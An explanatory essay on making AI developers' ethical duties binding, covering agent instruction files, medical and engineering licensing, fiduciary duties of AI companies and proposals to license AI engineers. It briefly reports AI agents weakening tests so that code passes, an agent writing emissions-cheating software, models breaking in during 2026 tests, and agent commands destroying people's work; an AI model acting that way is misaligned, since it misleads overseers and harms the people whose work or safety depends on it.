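Developers now delegate much of their programming to AI agents and write rules for them in files the agents read before starting work. In *Operationalizing Ethics for AI Agents*, Treude, Baltes and Cheong (2026) inspected 25 software projects and picked out six examples of ethical instructions. One tells the agent to "follow all guidelines for ethical AI", which is as vague as telling a developer to avoid harm. Another gives the agent a test for bias, and anyone can check whether the agent has run it. The agent runs the same qualifications under names such as John Smith and Lakshmi Patel and checks whether the results differ.

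In *Ethics by Configuration*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) extended this to 40,079 files from 8,893 open-source projects. They used two language models to find statements that matched Australia's eight AI ethics principles, and checked samples by hand. Such statements appeared in 39.4 per cent of the files. Accountability was the most common subject, at 20.6 per cent, and usually meant that a human had to approve an action. Wellbeing was the least common, at 0.6 per cent.

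The files mostly protect the people who write them. They include instructions for agents to keep passwords secret, admit failures, and not weaken tests just to make the code pass. Fewer statements concern the software's eventual users. Of the 93 files that Gao and colleagues examined under the heading of fairness, most dealt with translation or access for disabled people, and none dealt with discrimination. Some files include instructions to hide that AI wrote the code.

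These figures are evidence of what open-source developers think to write down, and they probably overstate the developers' interest in ethics. The study classes a rule against deleting a colleague's work as ethics-related, for example, but any sensible programmer would want that rule even without an interest in ethics. The projects also don't represent leading AI companies, whose internal rules may be different.

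Neither study tested whether agents follow the instructions. This would be easier to test on agents than on people, because a developer who repeated McNamara and colleagues' experiment would be influenced by their first answer. A company could give an agent the emissions task a thousand times with a written rule and a thousand times without it, and count how often it writes the cheating software in each case.

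Software can enforce some rules, so developers do not have to rely on obedience for those. One project's settings block a command that discards unsaved work, because it had destroyed people's work several times. The block works whether or not the agent understands the reason for it. Developers could enforce a few of their own duties in the same way, for example by blocking a release until an independent reviewer has signed off the safety tests. They cannot do this for a duty as open as "avoid harm", because a program can only block actions that somebody has described precisely enough for it to detect.

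## How do medicine and engineering make such duties binding, and could AI development copy them?

A doctor who seriously mistreats patients can lose the right to practise medicine, whereas an AI engineer can ignore every code of ethics in computing and keep working. Most of the control over doctors comes from licences, disciplinary boards and lawsuits. Oaths do little by themselves, although people who notice the contrast between the two professions often call for a Hippocratic oath for AI developers.

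### What doctors promise

The phrase "first, do no harm" does not appear in the Hippocratic oath. In the ancient Greek text, doctors swear to use treatment to help the sick, as far as their ability and judgement allow, and never to injure or wrong them. They also promise not to give anyone a deadly drug. The closest wording is in another Hippocratic work, *Epidemics*, which advises doctors "to help, or at least to do no harm".

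*The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai, 2021) notes that many people wrongly believe doctors still take the ancient Hippocratic Oath. Many medical graduates instead recite a modern version or the Declaration of Geneva, which the World Medical Association adopted after doctors in Germany and Japan took part in atrocities during the Second World War. In the current declaration, doctors promise to make the patient's health and wellbeing their first consideration and not to use medical knowledge to violate human rights, even under threat. The declaration contains no general promise to avoid harm.

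A literal ban on harm would rule out much of medicine, since surgeons cut people open and chemotherapy poisons them. Doctors weigh the expected harm of a treatment against its expected benefit, and the patient decides whether to have the treatment. A surgeon may recommend a hip operation that carries a 1 in 100 risk of a serious complication if it would probably end years of pain. But the surgeon must explain the risk, and may not operate on a competent adult who refuses. Operating without consent is normally unlawful even if the operation succeeds.

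In 1979, Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out the most influential list of principles in medical ethics, which consists of respect for autonomy, non-maleficence, beneficence and justice. Ethicists work out what such broad principles require in particular situations, a process they call specification. Mittelstadt (2019) observes in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that doctors rarely refer to these principles when treating patients. They rely mostly on hospital policies and on precedents from similar cases. The American Medical Association's code, which dates from 1847, now contains detailed opinions on many practices. It forbids doctors to assist in torture, for example, so a military doctor under orders does not have to derive that rule from non-maleficence.

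### Licences and malpractice suits

American medicine became stricter partly because patients sued. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, Sharma recounts that perhaps half of Harvard's medical students in the mid-1800s could not write, and that even educated surgeons who dropped an instrument would pick it up and carry on. After a wave of malpractice suits, doctors campaigned for compulsory licences and longer training to win back the public's trust.

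A board in each state decides who may practise medicine. It investigates complaints and can fine doctors, send them for more training, restrict their work, or suspend or revoke their licences. An injured patient can also sue for malpractice. The jury traditionally decides whether the doctor did what competent colleagues would have done, and other doctors testify about what that is. A doctor can follow a minority approach if responsible colleagues support it.

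This system works less well in practice than on paper. Many boards are short of money and staff, and Sharma quotes a common complaint that professional discipline is "too slow, too secret, too soft, and too self-regulated". A study of New York hospitals in 1984 found that fewer than 2 per cent of patients injured by negligence filed a claim. Still, doctors know that they could lose their livelihood if they cut corners. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis of research on codes of conduct in which the mere existence of a code had no detectable effect on unethical behaviour. Codes made a difference only where organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture.

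### The engineer's seal

A 1912 code for American electrical engineers made protecting a client's or employer's interests the engineer's first professional obligation. Since the 1970s, the main engineering codes have instead required engineers to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". If someone overrules an engineer's judgement in a way that endangers life or property, the code of the National Society of Professional Engineers also requires the engineer to notify their employer or client and any other appropriate authority.

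The engineer's seal helps enforce this rule. Generally, only a licensed engineer may approve the structural plans for a bridge or large public building, by signing and sealing them. A licence normally requires an accredited degree, about four years of experience and passes in two exams. Builders usually cannot get a permit without the seal, so an engineer can stop an unsafe project by refusing to give it.

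The seal also settles who is responsible. In 1981, two walkways collapsed in the lobby of Kansas City's Hyatt Regency hotel and killed 114 people. A late change to their support rods had doubled the load on some joints, and nobody had checked whether they could bear it. One engineer argued that everyone on the project was responsible only for their own part. As Sharma recounts, a committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers rejected this defence and held that the engineer who seals a design is responsible for every structural element in it. Missouri revoked the licences of two engineers. The seal did not prevent the disaster, but the committee's rule largely solves the problem of many hands, because everyone knows in advance who will be responsible for the design.

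Most American engineers never use a seal, and roughly four in five have no licence. Nearly every state has an "industrial exemption" for at least some engineers who work for manufacturers, utilities or similar companies. The usual justification is that the company is liable for its products and that regulators inspect the most dangerous ones. In 2018, excess pressure in a gas network north of Boston set off fires and explosions that killed one person and damaged more than 100 buildings. No licensed engineer had reviewed the plans for the work that caused the excess pressure. Massachusetts then began requiring a licensed engineer to approve such plans.

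The industrial exemption would cover AI companies, so copying American engineering's current licensing rules would leave nearly all AI developers without a licence. Something similar has already happened with software engineers, whom Texas began licensing in 1998. A national exam followed in 2013, but the examiners dropped it in 2019 after only 81 people had taken it. Most programmers had no reason to sit it, because they could do the same work without a licence.

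### Chemists and the treaty behind their code

Scientists in hazardous fields have oaths too. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the atomic bomb project in 1944, called for a Hippocratic oath for scientists in his 1995 Nobel Peace Prize lecture. In 2015, chemists from more than 20 countries wrote the Hague Ethical Guidelines, with support from the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. The guidelines ask chemists to use their science to benefit people and the environment, to guard against misuse, and to teach others about it, but no chemist can lose a job for breaking them.

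Chemists who develop or use chemical weapons face criminal penalties because the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty that took effect in 1997, requires member countries to make both a crime. Companies that produce certain chemicals above set amounts must declare them, and international inspectors can visit the plants. The treaty also bans any toxic chemical made for a hostile purpose, including new ones that aren't on a list. Lawmakers could combine the two approaches for AI by listing known dangers for inspectors to check and adding a general ban to cover the rest.

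The table compares doctors and engineers in the United States with members of ACM, the professional society for computing.

| Part of the duty | Medicine | Engineering | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes it | Licensed doctors | Licensed engineers, a minority of the field | ACM members |
| To whom | Mainly the patient | The public first, then clients and employers | Everyone affected |
| What triggers it | Taking on a patient | Approving a design, or being overruled on a danger | Any negative consequence or sign of risk |
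| What that party must do | Act in the patient's interests, with consent | Approve only safe designs and report dangers | Minimise harm and report risks |
| How well | As competent colleagues would | As competent colleagues would, and to the building code | "As much as possible" |
| How the party shows compliance | Medical records, consent forms, continuing education | Calculations and sealed plans | Mostly open |
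| What follows a breach | Damages, or loss of the right to practise | Damages, or loss of the right to seal plans | At most, expulsion from ACM |

Doctors and engineers also owe narrower duties than ACM members do, which makes the duties easier to enforce. A doctor mainly has to look after particular patients, and an engineer's seal covers a particular design.

### Is AI development still unlike medicine?

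In 2019, Mittelstadt argued that ethical principles would probably achieve less in AI than they had in medicine, because AI development lacked common aims, fiduciary duties, a professional history, proven methods, and ways to hold people accountable. Seven years later, some of these differences have narrowed.

Medicine and AI development still differ greatly in their aims. Doctors and patients broadly want the same thing, and doctors must put the patient's interests first, whereas an AI company may gain from something bad for its users. Two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, are now public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. But only shareholders can sue to enforce that balance. Many doctors also earn more if they treat more, and Mittelstadt accepts that hospitals face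 commercial pressure. But a doctor who recommends a useless operation is breaking a long-established duty, while someone who designs a chatbot persona to keep lonely people subscribed may not be breaking any.

Medicine developed many of its norms in response to scandals. The Nuremberg Code followed the Nazi experiments, and the Belmont Report followed the Tuskegee study. In Mittelstadt's view, AI had not yet had similar scandals that turned its obligations into specific duties. It has now had several alarming incidents, including suicides of chatbot users and break-ins by models during tests. But lawmakers, courts and companies have written most of the resulting rules, and AI developers still have no shared institution that could turn lessons from these incidents into norms for the whole field.

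Methods have improved more since Mittelstadt wrote. At that time, researchers had tried out ways of building ethical values into technology mostly at universities, and had little evidence that these worked in companies. Developers can now test models for dangerous capabilities before release and run randomised trials of how an assistant affects loneliness. Medicine is still ahead in acting on such evidence. If a trial shows that a drug does more harm than good, a regulator can withdraw it and committees of doctors can rewrite their guidelines. A company that finds that its assistant makes people lonelier usually decides for itself what to do.

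Accountability has changed the most. The European Union can fine developers, California can penalise those that ignore their own safety frameworks, and injured users have sued companies. Nearly all of these penalties fall on companies, whereas a medical board punishes individual doctors. Penalising companies may suit AI. Mittelstadt wanted AI ethics to shift its focus from individual professionals to organisations, since attention to unethical individuals can distract from harmful business models. But he also recommended licensing the developers of high-risk systems, such as police facial recognition.

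### Do developers owe their users loyalty?

Some developers may already have fiduciary duties like a doctor's. In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, the philosopher Benjamin Lange argues that companies owe such duties to long-term users of their assistants. These companies make decisions that affect users' mental health, time and judgement. Users cannot check those decisions, and they come to rely on the company as they tell the assistant more about themselves.

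A company owes users a fiduciary duty only if it has undertaken to act in their interest. Power and reliance are not enough, since an employer has power over employees without being their fiduciary. Lange thinks AI companies make this undertaking through design. An assistant built for advice or companionship seems attentive and concerned for the user, which invites people to trust the company behind it. Fiduciary law can recognise such an undertaking even if the company denies it in its terms of service.

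Four duties follow, and a company can breach each of them without harming anyone:

| Duty | What it requires | A breach that harms nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Do not put the company's interests above the user's | The team responsible for renewals decides how the assistant responds to lonely users, who happen to be fine |
| Care | Find out what a competent developer would know | The company never checks whether users are getting lonelier, and they are not |
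| Good faith | Change the assistant only for purposes that users could reasonably expect | The company makes the assistant argue with users because it thinks this is good for them, and it is right |
| Candour | Tell users the important facts, including planned changes | A companion promises always to be there, although the company has made no commitment to keep it running |

Lange compares the breach of loyalty to a trustee's investing the trust's money in a business she personally profits from. The trustee has done wrong even if the investment succeeds, because the beneficiary was entitled to a decision free of that conflict.

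This avoids much of the difficulty with baselines, because a court can find disloyalty just by examining how the company made its decisions. Even if a breach causes no loss, the court can make the fiduciary hand over the profit. In *Boardman v Phipps* (1966), a solicitor used information he had gained while acting for a trust to make a profitable investment for himself. The trust profited too, but he still had to give up his gains, minus a payment for his work. If a company earned $5 million in renewals by breaching its duty of loyalty, its users could seek that money without proving that any of them had become lonelier.

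A duty of loyalty could be very demanding. Under fiduciary principles, a company has to eliminate a conflict of interest if it can. If it can't, it must keep the conflict from influencing its decisions, for instance by separating the team that tracks renewals from the team that designs the assistant. If it can do neither, it must stop the activity. A financial adviser's commission is separate from the advice, but AI companies may use engagement as a training target, which makes the conflict much harder to isolate. Lange does not object to profit, but some companies would have to change how they train their assistants.

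The claim about an undertaking is the weakest part of the argument. A good salesperson also seems attentive, and courts are generally reluctant to treat a company as its customers' fiduciary. The argument works well for a companion sold as a friend or an app that gives health advice. Lange extends it to a general-purpose assistant that someone has customised and used for months, but this extension is harder to accept if the person mostly used the assistant to write code.

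The duty of good faith could also hinder a company trying to protect people. Suppose a trial shows that the persona makes users lonelier, and the company makes it less affectionate. Some users will object that they never agreed to this, and a sudden change can hurt them. After an undisclosed update altered how companions behaved on the app Replika, the share of posts about mental health in a user community rose about fivefold. Lange would allow a change made for genuine safety reasons but would require a stronger justification for one based mainly on the company's view of what is good for users. The trial would help provide that justification, and the company could reduce the shock by giving notice.

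Lange leaves open who owes these duties when people run or retrain a model on their own computers. A company might therefore escape them by publishing its model's weights.

### Users and shareholders

The idea of technology companies as fiduciaries is older than AI assistants. The law professor Jack Balkin proposed that companies such as Facebook and Google should owe their users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, as doctors and lawyers do. *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2020) reports that the proposal won support in both main American parties and that lawmakers drew on it in federal and state privacy bills.

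*A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (Khan and Pozen, 2019) is the best-known reply. Facebook's directors already owe fiduciary duties to its shareholders, whose interests will often conflict with those of users. If Facebook had to put users first, it could hardly keep a business that depends on tracking them for advertisers. Khan and Pozen also feared that the fiduciary label would make lawmakers complacent about the companies' power and lead them to give up on stronger regulation.

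Directors' duty to shareholders leaves room for a legal duty to users. Directors may not break the law to increase profits, so the duty to users would limit what they could do for shareholders, as safety and tax laws already do. Banks with shareholders manage trusts for their customers, and investment companies owe fiduciary duties to their clients. These businesses survive partly because they can charge for loyal service. A company that sells subscriptions to an AI assistant could do the same, though it would still be tempted to keep subscribers who would be better off leaving. The conflict between the two duties would be worse if advertisers paid for the assistant and users got it free.

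They summarise two of their other objections in *Symposium*. The first is that Facebook merely connects users to a network and does not give them individual professional judgement, as a doctor does. This objection is much weaker for AI assistants, which do give individual advice. The second is that patients understand the basic terms of their relationship with a doctor, while most of Facebook's users did not know that it classified their interests. Many users of an AI assistant probably know just as little about how the company trained it.

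The fear of complacency is also partly justified. "Be loyal" is almost as vague as "avoid harm", and courts could take years to decide what it requires. Lange's narrower version, which is meant to complement regulation, partly addresses this. Even so, if lawmakers think that training an assistant to maximise renewals is disloyal, they could forbid that practice directly. Companies would know what to avoid, and an auditor could check their training records. A general duty of loyalty would then cover tricks that the lawmakers had not thought of.

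### Sharma's plan to license AI engineers

In 2025, Sharma proposed that the United States license the engineers who build commercial AI. One of her examples is the rush to produce AI tools during the Covid-19 pandemic, when developers built, tested and released some of them within four weeks. A review of 62 systems for detecting the disease in scans or predicting its course found none fit for clinical use, although hospitals had already adopted some tools.

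Under Sharma's plan, a federal board of experts and members of the public would decide which work requires a licence. Training a model would require one, but the board would have to decide whether gathering data or testing does too. Applicants would need an accredited education, which should cover safety, security and ethics, and would have to show that they are competent.

The profession would also write detailed technical standards. Sharma's model is the manual that American psychiatrists use to diagnose mental disorders. Thousands of experts spent six years on it, tested drafts in the field and invited public criticism. An engineer who broke the standards could be fined, suspended or lose their licence. Like the engineer who seals the plans for a building, whoever gave final approval to a product would be responsible for all of it, from the training data to the safety tests.

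The plan's main attraction is that it would help engineers refuse harmful work. Strümke and colleagues describe developers who find that a hiring tool discriminates against minorities. They can complain, but the company can ignore them and threaten to replace them. A binding code would protect them because any replacement would have to follow it too. Sharma told Gosier (2026), in *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic 'Oath' for Developers*, that engineers could then reject an order from above "without having to resign". If the law required a licensed engineer to approve the companion persona, an engineer who had seen the trial results could withhold approval, and the company would have to find another who was willing to risk their licence.

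The company could still fire the engineer who refused, so a licensing law would also have to forbid retaliation. Medicine has had a related problem with managers interfering in treatment, so many states bar companies that doctors do not own from practising medicine. Investors often get round this by setting up a separate company that gains influence by running the business side of a practice.

Sharma exempts research laboratories and open-source communities because they do not sell a service to the public. If companies could class the tests that led to the 2026 break-ins as research, the exemption could cover those too. It could also weaken Sharma's suggestion that the profession might forbid its members to publish the weights of highly capable models. Under such a ban, Meta could not order a licensed engineer to publish the weights, but it might use the exemption to argue that the work needed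 no licence.

### Does AI have standards to enforce?

In *AI Malpractice*, Choi (2024) doubts that courts should treat AI developers as professionals yet. Doctors meet Choi's three conditions for that treatment: their science is so uncertain that they must rely on judgement, even competent work sometimes ends badly, and society needs the service anyway.

AI clearly meets the condition about bad outcomes, but it is less clear that developing AI requires judgement. Developers choose a model's structure and training settings largely by trial and error, but most stay close to what has worked before. They have better numerical tests than ordinary programmers, although Choi calls AI testing "not yet a mature science" and notes that models often perform worse in the real world than in tests. Choi thought in 2024 that society did not depend on AI as it does on doctors and lawyers. The condition about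 dependence is easier to meet in 2026, now that many people use AI for work and advice.

For now, Choi prefers strict liability, which makes developers liable even if they were careful. If experts later agree on basic standards for much of the work, courts could apply ordinary reasonable care to that work and keep the professional standard for the parts that still depend on judgement.

ACM opposed licensing software engineers in 1999 partly because it thought the field was not ready. Sharma argues that immaturity is a reason to create a profession, because licensing would push engineers to develop the missing standards. Medicine offers some support, since American states were licensing doctors when bacteriology was still a young science. But an early licence may test the wrong things. An exam written in 2019 would have included little about controlling AI agents, and an engineer who passed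 it might know less about current dangers than a recent graduate.

Licensing could even weaken the law. Under Sharma's plan, courts would judge engineers by the customs of their field, as they traditionally judge doctors. If no AI company checks whether its assistant makes people lonelier, an engineer who skips the check has followed custom and would probably win a lawsuit. Under ordinary negligence law, a court could decide that the whole industry was careless, as Judge Hand did with the tugs that had no radios. Sharma wants courts to defer to custom so that juries do not punish careful engineers for unavoidable errors. Jotwell, an online journal of legal reviews, adds that the professional standard would strengthen people pushing for better practices. The standard would help once good practices were common, but until then it would protect engineers who followed bad ones.

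Choi argues that a licence is neither necessary nor sufficient for the professional standard, so a legislature could license AI engineers and still let juries reject their customs.

### Guilds, rivals and AI-written code

Licensing can also protect people who already have licences from competition. Nearly a third of American workers are in licensed occupations. Cosmetologists need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. North Carolina's dental board, which dentists controlled, told non-dentists to stop offering teeth whitening. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the board was not immune from antitrust law, because the state was not actively supervising it.

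To reduce this risk, Sharma suggests giving the board as many members from outside the profession as inside it, and letting a separate agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission, enforce the standards. These precautions are sensible, but in AI much of the relevant expertise is inside a few large companies, whose employees would probably write many of the standards. Even acting in good faith, they could recommend tests that only a large company can afford. Sharma hopes a portable licence would help engineers leave to start competing companies, but that seems less likely if compliance is very expensive.

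Foreign competition is another limit. Sharma told Gosier that the United States will not slow down unless its rivals do, because China is producing comparably powerful models. But the government could require a licensed engineer to approve any AI product sold in the country, wherever its developer was based. It could enforce this against companies with American customers and offices, but could do little about a model that people download from abroad. Medical boards rarely face this problem because most patients see their doctors in person.

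AI now writes much of the code at leading AI companies, which undermines a licence based on who does the programming. It also weakens Strümke and colleagues' argument, because if an engineer refuses an order, the company may be able to give the work to an AI agent, which has no licence to lose.

The engineer's seal is more useful here because it depends on who approves a design, not who drew it. Unlicensed staff already draft many of the plans that engineers seal. But the engineer must supervise the work, and state boards punish engineers who seal plans they have barely looked at. Supervising AI agents properly could take more time than anyone has. If agents change 50,000 lines of code in a week and an engineer can carefully review 400 lines an hour, a full review takes 125 hours.

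Even someone who read every line of a model's code could not calculate whether it would make a particular user lonelier, whereas an engineer can calculate whether a joint will hold a walkway. University of Oxford researchers observed in 2016 that professional codes assume professionals can control what they make, while the makers of an AI system may be unable to predict what it will do.

The engineer could more realistically certify specific facts about the evidence. Before a release, the engineer could confirm that the company ran the required tests and that no result crosses a limit set in advance, and could check the testers' statement that they reported every result. The engineer could use AI to search the records, but would need access to the raw data and enough time to check samples personally.

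Such a rule would also require far fewer licences. The American nuclear regulator licenses the people who operate a plant's controls, not everyone who works on nuclear power, and each licence covers a particular plant. A government could license only the people who approve releases at companies that build frontier models or companion apps. It would not need to define "AI engineer", and most programmers and small companies would be unaffected. But the rules would need to be strict enough to prevent harm, because a licensed engineer would have to approve a persona that made 10,000 people lonelier if the rules allowed it.
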